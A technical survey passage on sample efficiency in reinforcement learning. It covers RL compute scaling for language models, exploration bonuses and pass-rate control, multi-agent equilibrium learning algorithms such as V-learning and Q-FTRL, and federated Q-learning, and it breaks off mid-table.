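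Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training only because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as text training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of text training. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that the two costs were already equal for Grok 4 by July 2025.

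In reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, accepts that much of the benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer answers. But it objects that the 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points read off charts, and that a better algorithm can change the slope. In one study, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less computing power than o1 or o3 used. If OpenAI's slope doubled too, Ord's 10,000 would fall to 100 and his million to a thousand. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's slope, which nobody outside the company can measure well.

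Epoch AI also argues that the cost of long answers is temporary. Reaching about 27% on the benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The newer model costs more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models behind part of this trend. Reinforcement learning can also make a model succeed at tasks that the earlier version failed however long it worked, and an exchange rate between the two kinds of computing can't account for that.

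The low information in each verdict does not by itself explain a shallow slope. If every bit took a million times more compute throughout training, the curve would shift right on a logarithmic scale but stay just as steep. For the slope to be lower, efficiency has to fall faster as training goes on, perhaps because the remaining tasks need longer attempts or have lower pass rates.

Ord wrote in November 2025 that reasoning ability might jump once or twice more before scaling became expensive. Models have improved quickly since then, but companies publish little about how they divide their computing power, so it is hard to tell how much this improvement counts against the forecast.

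### What the base model has to know

The arithmetic of pass rates suggests that a base model must already succeed sometimes. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) make this precise in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* by counting verdicts separately from the answers the learner has to generate.

They measure the base model by its coverage coefficient:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}.$$

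Here $x$ is a task, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi^\star$ is the best policy that doesn't move too far from the base model. A large coefficient $C$ means poor coverage. For example, if $\pi^\star$ gives a certain proof half the time and the base model gives it once in two million attempts, $C$ is at least a million.

A learner that only samples from its current policy needs about $C$ verdicts in the worst case. A learner that actively seeks out unfamiliar answers needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe an answer. For 10 features and an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 verdicts, ignoring constants and logarithms. This number doesn't depend on the base model.

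However, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm must still generate about $C$ answers, unless it gets verdicts on a fixed share of all possible answers. This requirement has a cap, because a policy that stays close to the base model can't raise any answer's probability without limit. In their hard case, one hidden answer earns a high reward. The learner can adjust the model's weights and sample again, but the hidden answer stays rare unless the adjustment is already in almost exactly the right direction. The learner must therefore either search through a number of directions exponential in $d$ or sample from the base model until the answer turns up.

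Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to both limits:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model and asks for verdicts only if the difference between the two answers' features is unlike those it has already seen.
2. It fits a formula for the reward to these verdicts by regression.
3. It draws more answers from the base model and keeps those with a high predicted reward more often, ignoring predictions for unfamiliar features. The verdicts on these answers improve the formula.

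The algorithm needs few verdicts because it discards most answers unchecked. This helps when a person or a slow proof checker has to judge each answer. For a mathematics problem with a known result, checking takes very little compute and generating the attempt takes most of it, so the relevant limit is the lower bound on generated answers. If a model succeeds once in a billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it writes $10^{13}$ tokens per success, about as many as Ord assumes for GPT-4's entire training text.

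Foster and colleagues also prove that changing the training objective, for example by adding a bonus, isn't enough in general. A data-efficient algorithm that explores only with policies of the ordinary form can't run in polynomial time, even when coverage is good. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by filtering answers as it generates them. The proofs apply to a simplified model, equivalent to a network with all layers frozen except the last.

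Exploring token by token takes fewer attempts, under a further assumption about the best policy. Suppose an answer depends on 50 choices and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then gets the whole answer right on average once in $2^{50}$ attempts, as in a combination lock with 50 steps. The coefficient for each separate choice, however, is only 2. The algorithm has to restart from partial answers, which is easy with text.

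Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning in practice adds anything to what the base model can do. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Punjwani and Goldblum cite one study in which base models overtook their trained versions at large $k$, which suggests that training had narrowed the set of problems the model could solve. They also cite studies in which long training widened that set, or in which models combined old skills into new ones. In their own runs with Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary training raised the share of problems solved by 2.2 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by 0.8 with 64. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the starting model could already solve within 64 attempts.

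### Bonuses for novelty

Since about 2024, researchers have tried most of the classical exploration methods on language models. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists upper-confidence bonuses for final answers, the prediction-error bonus RND, and scores for novelty of meaning. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) adds pseudo-counts and posterior sampling to the list. It concludes from its experiments that deliberate exploration is a viable way to extend what models can do.

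Some of the formulas come almost directly from the theory. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) represents each attempt as a vector $\phi$ of 256 numbers taken from the model's internal state and gives it a bonus of the form $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$, where $\Sigma$ summarizes all the attempts at the same task in the batch. LSVI-UCB uses the square root of nearly the same expression, but its matrix covers all past data. Because the language-model version compares attempts only within a batch, an approach can keep earning a bonus after the model has tried it thousands of times, as long as it is rare in each batch.

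*Count Counts* (2025) addresses a problem that also affected UCRL2, in which separate bonuses add up to far more than the real uncertainty. If 10,000 tokens were equally and independently uncertain, the total would be 100 times too large. The method therefore combines the uncertainties before taking the square root. It also filters the bonuses, because rewarding novelty at too many tokens made training unstable and encouraged aimless exploration.

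Punjwani and Goldblum ran the clearest test of whether a bonus helps. They compared DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, with the same method plus an RND bonus, running each of several bonus sizes three times. The bonus made the model's answers more varied but lowered its average score in mathematics. On tests of general knowledge and other skills, the model ended up below its starting level, though the drops were modest. Answers were marked right or wrong only in mathematics, so nothing in the training corrected damage to other skills.

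A method called ExpDis worked better. It uses two copies of the model, an explorer and a student. The explorer trains with the bonus for 200 steps, and a filter then keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 solutions. The student learns from these, then trains for 100 steps without the bonus. The full version repeats this cycle over several rounds with several explorers, starting each round from the last student. The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-1.7B on the five benchmarks.

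| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| ExpDis, full version | 51.8% | 83.0% |

The full version solved 9 percentage points more problems within 64 attempts than the starting model did, so it did more than improve reliability. Novelty alone doesn't explain the results, because a single round scored slightly below DAPO on the 2024 AIME problems when either the filter or the student's own reinforcement learning was removed.

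The bonus in these experiments also guides exploration less than a bonus in UCBVI does. The explorer receives it only for correct attempts, because otherwise it could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense. If every attempt at a problem fails, the bonus is zero and can't guide the search. It rewards finding another way to solve a problem, but it can help the model find a first solution only indirectly, by keeping its approaches varied.

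Adding a bonus directly to the reward helped little, as in the Atari experiments. Keeping the explorer separate avoids the conflict between the two goals, much as MOCA's artificial reward for exploration does.

### Getting more out of each attempt

Companies have begun to treat sample efficiency in this kind of training as a separate problem. *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (Golatkar, 2026), on Amazon's research site, gives five lessons for helping agents learn more from every training run. AWS AI Labs' *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* describes earlier Amazon work in which reinforcement learning significantly raised the success rates of personal assistants and of agents that look up documents, even with fairly small training sets.

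Zhu, Zhang and colleagues at Baidu report the most detailed measurements from 2026 in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*. They try to keep pass rates near 50%, where each pass-or-fail result gives the most information. Eight attempts with four successes also give 16 success-failure pairs to compare, while eight attempts with one success give only seven.

Their method, Prefix Sampling, reuses the beginnings of earlier attempts. If only one or two of eight attempts passed, the model continues from the beginning of a successful one, which makes the task easier. If six or seven passed, it continues from the beginning of a failed one, which makes the task harder. The method adjusts the length of these beginnings to bring the pass rate close to 50%, and it trains only on the tokens the model newly writes.

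The table shows how many training steps each model needed to match the best score of ordinary training, within the variation between evaluations. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

| Model | Benchmark | Steps, ordinary training | Steps, Prefix Sampling | Speed-up in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 410 | 290 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | SWE-bench Verified | 300 | 170 | 2.01 |
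| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 260 | 190 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 230 | 140 | 1.68 |

For the 14B model, the number of usable groups in a batch of 64 rose from about 26 to 37, and the best score rose from 27.4% to 29.5%. Each score is the average of eight evaluations of a single training run, so randomness in training may explain some of the differences.

Most of the speedup came from making easy tasks harder. In a separate comparison using the 4B model, training was 1.92 times as fast with both kinds of beginnings, but only 1.13 times as fast when the algorithm helped with hard tasks and left easy ones unchanged. The formula for $H(p)$ helps explain this, since an episode gives as little information at a pass rate of 7 in 8 as at 1 in 8.

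The method still can't help with a task that the model never solves, because the head start that shortens the search is copied from one of the model's own successful attempts.

Feedback can also contain more than a pass-or-fail result. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) also shows the learner written critiques of earlier failures, and reports that training then took less than half as many steps. At Ord's 3 bits per token, a 100-token critique could carry 300 bits, compared with at most 1 for pass or fail. Only some of those bits would be relevant to the task, and a speed-up of a little over two times suggests that the learner used very few of them.

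## Several agents in one environment: what the proofs say

When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's rewards depend on the others' behaviour, which changes as they learn. "The best policy" also becomes ambiguous, because a policy that does well with one set of partners or opponents may fail with another. A proof about several agents therefore needs a definition of what they should learn, and the number of samples depends heavily on that definition.

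### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose two robots meet at a doorway that only one can pass at a time. Each chooses GO or WAIT. A robot that waits gets a reward of 0.5 whatever the other does. A robot that goes gets 1 if the other waits, but if both go, they collide and each gets 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently played policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. One equilibrium here is for the first robot always to go and the second always to wait. The first would drop from 1 to 0.5 by waiting, and the second from 0.5 to 0 by going. Swapping the roles gives a second equilibrium. In a third, each robot independently chooses at random, going half the time. Going then earns 0.5 on average, the same as waiting, so neither robot can gain by changing its policy alone, but they collide in a quarter of their meetings.

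If a traffic light uses a single coin flip to decide which robot goes, the robots never collide and each earns 0.75 on average. A robot that ignored the light would earn only 0.5, whether it always went or always waited. The traffic light is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), in which agents' actions may be correlated and no agent gains by committing in advance to a different policy. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, but the traffic light is not a Nash equilibrium because the robots don't choose independently.

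A Markov game extends this to many states and steps. It is an MDP with $m$ agents, where agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions. A joint action lists one action for each agent, and the next state and everyone's rewards depend on the whole list. Write $V_i^{\pi}$ for agent $i$'s value when all agents follow the joint policy $\pi$. The joint policy is within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium if

$$\max_i\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}\Big]\le\varepsilon ,$$

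where $\pi_{-i}$ is how the other agents play under $\pi$. In words, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another policy while the rest carry on as before. For a Nash equilibrium, $\pi$ must also consist of independent policies.

### Ten agents and ten billion joint actions

Ten agents with ten actions each have $10^{10}$ joint actions. The plainest way to find an equilibrium is to estimate the transition probabilities for all of them and solve the estimated game. Chen and colleagues give the cost of this method with simulator access. It takes about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each combination of state, step and joint action, or in total

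$$\frac{SH^4\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

By this formula, a single agent with ten actions needs a billion samples when there are 100 states, a horizon of 50 and an error of 2.5. Ten agents with ten actions each need $10^{18}$. A simulator that runs a thousand steps per second would take 32 million years to collect them, and an eleventh agent would multiply that time by ten. Researchers call this exponential growth in the number of agents the curse of multiagency.

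Checking an equilibrium takes much less information than the whole game contains. We only need to know what each agent could gain by changing its own action while the others keep their policies. With ten agents and ten actions each, that is 100 numbers per state and step instead of $10^{10}$. But these 100 numbers change whenever the other agents change their policies.

### Learning while the others change

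An agent can treat the others as part of its environment, but the environment then keeps changing, and upper confidence bounds no longer work. If a robot earned 1 by choosing GO while the other robot was still waiting, its average reward for GO stays high long after the other robot has started choosing GO too.

Adversarial bandit algorithms avoid this problem because their regret is small even if an opponent chooses the losses in every round. A common one, exponential weights, gives each action a probability that falls exponentially with its total estimated loss. The agent sees a loss only for the action it took, so it divides that loss by the action's probability. For example, if an action has probability 0.1 and loss 0.5, the agent records a loss of 5 when it takes the action and 0 when it doesn't, which averages to 0.5. Over $T$ rounds with $A$ actions, the regret compared with the best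 single action is of order $\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In a one-step game, low regret for every agent leads directly to a CCE:

1. Let all agents run such an algorithm for $T$ rounds and keep a record of what they played.
2. Afterwards, pick a round at random and have every agent repeat what it did in that round. Each agent's expected reward is then its average reward over the record.
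3. If agent $i$ had always played one fixed action instead, its average would have been higher by at most its regret divided by $T$, which is about $\sqrt{A_i/T}$.
4. This is the condition for a CCE with an error of $\sqrt{A_i/T}$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $A_i/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

With ten actions and an error of 0.05, that is 4,000 rounds. The number of agents affects this total only by logarithmic factors, because every agent gets an observation in each round.

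### V-learning

*V-Learning* (2021) extends this idea to many states and steps, as do Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*. In the version by Song and colleagues, each agent keeps a value estimate for every state and step, which starts at $H$, and a set of probabilities for its own actions. At each step of an episode, it does the following:

1. It draws an action from its probabilities and observes its reward and the next state.
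2. It moves its estimate for the current state towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state plus a bonus. After $t$ visits, the bonus is of order $\sqrt{H^3A_i/t}$.
3. It turns the gap between this outcome and the highest possible total into a loss, and updates its probabilities by exponential weights.

The bonus covers both random noise and the bandit algorithm's regret in that state, so the estimate stays above what the agent could have earned from there by deviating. Optimism has the same purpose here as in UCBVI, but the bandit algorithm chooses the actions.

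V-learning gets its name from storing only the value $V$ of each state. A table of values for every joint action would need $10^{10}$ entries per state and step. Here each agent stores one value and ten probabilities while it learns. The method finds a CCE in about

$$\frac{H^5S\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes},$$

which depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has. In the example, that is 50 billion episodes, or 2.5 trillion steps.

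The policy it produces is awkward to use. The agents pick a past episode at random, and at each step they pick a random earlier visit to the current state and choose actions with the probabilities they used then. They must all make the same random picks, so they need a shared random signal, like a traffic light. If the two robots learned to take turns but then made these picks separately, they would again collide in a quarter of their meetings. The agents must also store their past policies, and their behaviour depends on more than the current state.

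*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends V-learning so that it can output a Markov policy, which depends only on the current state and step. The extension also works with function approximation.

### Q-FTRL and the remaining gap

With a simulator, the agents can do better. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm called Q-FTRL, named after "follow the regularized leader", the family of methods that includes exponential weights. The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode and runs about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds at each step. In every round, each agent requests one transition for each pair of a state and one of its own actions, and the simulator draws the other agents' actions from their current probabilities. The agents then update their estimates and probabilities. After the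 last round, they add a variance-based bonus to the resulting values and go back one step.

In the example, this means taking 100 samples in each of 20,000 rounds for each of 5,000 combinations of state and step, or 10 billion samples in all. The output is a Markov policy, and the guarantee has no burn-in. For a single agent with a simulator, sampling all actions equally often is enough, but here the sampling has to follow the agents' current policies, so that few samples go to joint actions they have already learned to avoid.

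The table compares the number of transitions required, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The lower bound applies to any learner that finds an approximate CCE or Nash equilibrium, even if it can use a simulator.

| Method | Access | Transitions | Ten-agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the whole game | simulator | $SH^4\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{18}$ |
| V-learning | online | $SH^6\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.5\times10^{12}$ |
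| Q-FTRL | simulator | $SH^4\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Lower bound | simulator | $SH^4\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{9}$ |

Q-FTRL's bound is ten times the lower bound because each of the ten agents requests its own samples. In V-learning, all agents learn from the same step, so only the largest action count enters the bound, but the bound has two more factors of $H$ than Q-FTRL's. If all agents have equally many actions, V-learning's bound is smaller only with more than $H^2=2{,}500$ agents.

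In their November 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues conjecture that a better algorithm could match the lower bound. Q-FTRL already matches it, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of agents is fixed.

With only two agents, an algorithm whose sample requirement grows with the number of joint actions can need fewer samples than one whose requirement grows with the sum of the agents' action counts. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Its online algorithm needs about $H^4SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ steps, compared with $H^6S(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2$ for V-learning. With ten actions each and a horizon of 50, the first expression is 500 times smaller.

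This advantage appears only after a burn-in of about $SA_1A_2H^{10}$ steps, which is $10^{21}$ in the example. Nash-VI, an older algorithm with the same rate, has a burn-in of $S^3A_1A_2H^4$, or about $6\times10^{14}$. The newer algorithm has the shorter burn-in only when $S$ exceeds $H^3$, which is 125,000 states in the example.

### Why Nash equilibria are harder

V-learning and Q-FTRL avoid sample requirements that grow exponentially with the number of agents by settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). No algorithm can avoid this growth in general if it has to find a Nash equilibrium. Song and colleagues restate Rubinstein's 2016 theorem, which proves this for games with a single step, two actions per agent and no noise. To find a Nash equilibrium within some fixed error, a learner has to try a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

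The theorem assumes a learner whose failure probability shrinks exponentially in the number of agents, but the bound also applies to less reliable learners. If a learner succeeded half the time with few samples, one could run it repeatedly, test each proposed equilibrium by sampling the agents' possible deviations, and keep one that passed. This would multiply the number of samples only by a polynomial in the number of agents.

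Better communication doesn't help either, because the bound applies even to a central learner that controls all agents and sees all their rewards. Even if the learner knew the whole game, computing a Nash equilibrium would be intractable in general.

Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because if each player independently follows its own part of an approximate CCE, the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Q-FTRL finds such an equilibrium with about $SH^4(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

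A correlated equilibrium is stricter than a CCE but looser than a Nash equilibrium. No agent gains by disobeying its recommendation after seeing it, whereas in a CCE an agent must decide whether to follow its recommendations before seeing them. Learning a correlated equilibrium also avoids the curse. *V-Learning* gives a bound of $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when each agent has $A$ actions, which is $A$ times the bound for a CCE.

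Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, look for a general measure of how many samples it takes to learn an equilibrium. They extend the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures a single agent's trade-off between reward and information, to several agents. The gap between their upper and lower bounds is wider than for one agent, and they prove that no reasonable measure of this kind can close it. They also show that the problem is equivalent to one in which a single agent never sees its rewards. In the multi-agent problem, the learner has to minimise what agents could gain by deviating, which no episode reveals directly.

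### What a team pays for the best joint policy

An equilibrium can be a poor result for agents that share a goal. Suppose ten agents each set one wheel of a combination lock to one of ten digits, and all receive a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If at least two wheels are wrong, no agent can open the lock by changing only its own digit, so the joint action is a Nash equilibrium and a CCE even though every agent receives 0. Of the $10^{10}$ joint actions, only the 90 with exactly one wrong wheel are not equilibria, so a learner that stops at an equilibrium can stop at almost any joint action.

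To find the best joint policy, we can treat the team as one agent. A central controller that chooses all ten actions faces an ordinary MDP with $\prod_iA_i$ actions. The single-agent lower bound of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes holds for any number of actions, and in its hard environment the actions are unrelated to each other. We can label those actions with joint actions and get

$$\frac{SH^3\prod_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

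Separate agents can't do better than the controller, because it could simulate all of them. In the example, the controller needs $2\times10^{16}$ episodes, or $10^{18}$ steps, as many as it takes to estimate the whole game. So in the worst case, the plainest method is about as good as any for a team that wants the best joint policy. V-learning and Q-FTRL need fewer samples because they guarantee less than the best joint policy.

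The worst case assumes that each joint action has its own unrelated effect. If the team's reward in a one-step game were instead the sum of a contribution from each agent, the controller would need to estimate only 100 contributions, one for each action of each agent. A lock that clicked once for each correct wheel would work this way.

Potential games have a weaker kind of structure. In these games, there is a single function of the joint policy, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's value when that agent alone changes its policy. Team games are an example, with the shared value as the potential. Song and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Nash-CA:

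1. Hold all but one agent's policy fixed, and let that agent learn with a version of UCBVI, as if it were alone.
2. Do this for each agent in turn and measure how much each could improve.
3. Adopt the largest improvement if it exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, and start again. Otherwise stop.

Each adopted change raises the potential, so there can be at most $4\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ of them, where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the potential's upper limit. For a team whose total reward is at most 50, that is 80 changes. The cost is of order

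$$\frac{\Phi_{\max}H^3S\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes for small $\varepsilon$, or 4 billion in the ten-agent example. At an error of 2.5, however, another term that comes from UCBVI's burn-in adds about a trillion. This is still far below $2\times10^{16}$, and Nash-CA finds a Nash equilibrium rather than just a CCE. But in the lock without clicks, if two or more wheels are wrong at the start, no agent finds an improvement and the algorithm stops with a reward of zero.

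Song and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $H^2\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ for finding Nash equilibria in which no agent randomizes in team games. The number of samples needed for that goal must therefore grow with the sum of the action counts, whereas for a CCE it may depend on only the largest count.

### Exploring what no opponent would allow

Optimism has another weakness when agents compete. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Loftin, Saha and colleagues, 2021) shows that two optimistic players may explore states they could reach only by cooperating, which real opponents would never do.

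The smallest example is a zero-sum version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. The learner has tried every combination of actions except mutual cooperation, and it knows that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0.5. An optimistic learner assumes that mutual cooperation would give both players the maximum of 1, so it tries that next.

Mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium in this zero-sum game, whatever its payoff is, so a learner doesn't need to measure that payoff. The players' rewards add up to zero. If the first player would get at least 0.5 from mutual cooperation, the second would get at most −0.5 and would rather defect. If the first would get less than 0.5, it would defect itself.

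Loftin and colleagues call exploration strategically efficient if each player's exploration policy is always part of a Nash equilibrium in some game that fits the data. They change an existing algorithm, Optimistic ULCB, to meet this condition, and call the new version Strategic ULCB. Both versions keep an upper and a lower estimate of the first player's value for every pair of actions. In Optimistic ULCB, the first player uses the upper estimates while the second uses the lower ones, so both can expect to win at once. In Strategic ULCB, the first player still uses the upper estimates but assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply to them. The second player does the same with the lower estimates.

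Their main experiment uses copies of DeepSea, the grid in which an agent has to move right at every step to find the treasure. The first player chooses one of several grids with 20 rows. In all but one of them, the second player can immediately end the game in a tie. These grids are decoys, since learning to solve them never earns more than a tie against a sensible opponent. An optimistic learner explores them anyway, because it assumes the second player might also benefit from letting the game continue. A grid of this size has 420 combinations of reachable cell and action, so exploring 50 decoys could take up to 21,000 unnecessary episodes.

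The experiments had 10, 30 or 50 decoys. The optimistic algorithms needed samples roughly in proportion to the number of decoys, while the strategic algorithms needed only slightly more as decoys were added. The strategic algorithms did better with 50 decoys than the optimistic ones did with 10. This held for both ULCB and Nash-Q, a version that doesn't estimate transition probabilities.

The decoy game exaggerates the advantage by design, so Loftin and colleagues also tested games in which the players take turns for five or six moves and the final rewards are random. Strategic exploration was again faster. For Nash-Q, the advantage was largest in the games with six moves.

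Strategic ULCB is still an optimistic algorithm, and its worst-case regret bound is of the same order as the original's. It improves on the original by ruling out plans that depend on an opponent's help. The proof of strategic efficiency covers only two-player zero-sum games with deterministic transitions, and all the experiments used small tabular problems. In a team, agents are right to assume that the others will cooperate, so optimism doesn't cause this kind of waste.

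### Uncertain and very large environments

Agents often train in a simulator that differs slightly from the environment where they will work. A robust CCE accounts for this by defining each policy's value as its worst result over all environments close to the simulator. In a common version, an adversary can move up to a fraction $\rho$ of each transition's probability to worse states.

This makes it harder to learn from single samples. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely joint actions, one leading to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1. If the adversary can move half of the total probability, the worst-case values of the two actions are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. But if we average the transitions before applying the worst case, the adversary can move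 all the probability from the state worth 1 to the state worth 0, and the value is 0. V-learning and Q-FTRL rely on averages of single transitions, so they would get the wrong answer.

Wang's algorithm draws a batch of next states for the joint action that the agents choose, and all agents learn from the same batch. If $\rho$ is the same for every agent and $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$, it needs about

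$$\frac{SH^5D^4\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples. The best earlier guarantee for the same kind of uncertainty was $SH^3D\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$. For $\rho=0.1$ and the usual ten agents, the new formula gives $8\times10^{13}$ and the old one $2\times10^{17}$. With six agents or fewer, the old formula gives the smaller number. Greater precision is also expensive, since halving the error multiplies the new cost by 16 instead of 4.

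*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) removes the dependence on the number of states. Each agent has $d$ known features that describe the state and its own action. The average effect of its action must be linear in these features whatever policies the others follow, though the weights may change with those policies. With a simulator, the method needs $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, regardless of the number of agents. For ten features, that is $5\times10^{16}$ samples in the example.

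Gai and Shi apply the worst case after averaging over the other agents' actions, which avoids the problem in Wang's example but changes the definition of robustness. They also prove a regret bound of order $dH^2\max_iA_i\sqrt K$ for online learning. This bound brings the average loss down to 2.5 after about 10 billion episodes. The guarantee requires that the agents can collect data in environments that differ from the original one in harmful ways.

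Restricting how agents affect each other does not always reduce the number of samples needed. In an aggregative game, an agent's reward depends only on its own action and a summary of everyone else's, much as a driver's travel time depends on the amount of traffic but not on who is in each car. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) presents a version of V-learning for such games that needs about $SH^5\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same order that ordinary V-learning needs in any Markov game.

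## Many copies learning the same task in parallel

A company can train a thousand identical robots on the same task at once. Each robot learns in its own copy of the environment, and its actions don't affect the others' rewards, so the robots face a single MDP instead of a Markov game. They all need the same policy and can share what they learn.

In the best case, $M$ learners each need $1/M$ as many samples as one learner would, which researchers call a linear speedup. For 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 50 and an error of 2.5, the worst-case formula gives 20 million episodes, or about three years on one robot. With a linear speedup, a thousand robots would need 20,000 episodes each, which takes 28 hours.

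The total would still be 20 million episodes. One learner could run all the robots' episodes one after another and collect the same data, so a lower bound on the number of episodes a single learner needs also applies to the total for any group. Learning in parallel takes less time, but it doesn't reduce the electricity used or the wear on the robots.

A linear speedup is easy when the work splits into independent parts. For example, four hundred people can each toss a coin once and pool the results. Reinforcement learning is harder to split, because the learners have to communicate and because what to try next often depends on earlier results.

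### Averaging what the learners know

In federated reinforcement learning, learners send a central server their estimates instead of their raw data. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, analyse a simple version called FedSynQ, in which each learner has its own simulator:

1. Each learner draws one next state for every state and action, and updates its table of values by Q-learning.
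2. After a fixed number of updates, the learners send their tables to the server.
3. The server averages the tables and sends the result back, and the learners continue from there.

The environment never restarts, so a discount factor $\gamma$ on future rewards takes the place of the horizon. For example, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples each learner needs is

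$$\frac{SA}{M(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}.$$

The federated bound on the number of samples each learner needs falls in proportion to the number of learners. But a single learner using plain Q-learning needs only $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples for errors below 1, so the federated bound is better only with more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ learners. In the example, using up to a hundred learners brings no advantage over using one, while using a thousand cuts the samples each learner needs about tenfold.

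A single learner can also do better than plain Q-learning by using an improved version, variance-reduced Q-learning, which needs only $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples. FedSynQ's bound on samples per learner is lower than that only with more than $1/(1-\gamma)^2=10{,}000$ learners. With 1,000 learners, it is ten times as high.

Some of this disadvantage comes from the proof. With one learner, FedSynQ is plain Q-learning, yet its bound is 100 times the number of samples plain Q-learning needs.

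### How often learners have to communicate

Letting the learners work separately and averaging their tables once at the end would save bandwidth, but it fails because Q-learning estimates a state's value using its highest-rated action. The largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and a learner's estimate of each has a standard deviation of 1. The larger of the two estimates is 0.56 on average. If 100 learners each take their larger estimate and average the results, they still get 0.56. If they first average their estimates for each action and then take the larger average, they get 0.056. Without regular averaging, the overestimate also spreads to the states that lead to this one.

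Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, prove that learners of this kind need at least about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds of communication, ignoring logarithms, for adding learners to reduce the worst-case error substantially. With fewer rounds, that error shrinks only about as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of samples each learner takes per state-action pair, however many learners there are. Estimating the value of a fixed policy takes only one round, at the end, because it doesn't involve choosing the best action.

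Their algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, matches this lower bound and the one on samples, up to logarithms. It works in stages, each of which halves the error:

1. The learners together use many samples to estimate what one Bellman update would do to the current table, which they keep as a reference.
2. Each learner then improves the table in steps. It uses new samples only to estimate how the update for the improved table differs from the update for the reference. The two tables are similar, so these differences contain little noise.
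3. The learners average their results after every step, which keeps overestimates from building up.

The table compares the methods for 100 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 1 out of 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Learners | Samples per learner | Total samples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 1 | $10^{11}$ | $10^{11}$ | none |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | 1 | $10^9$ | $10^9$ | none |
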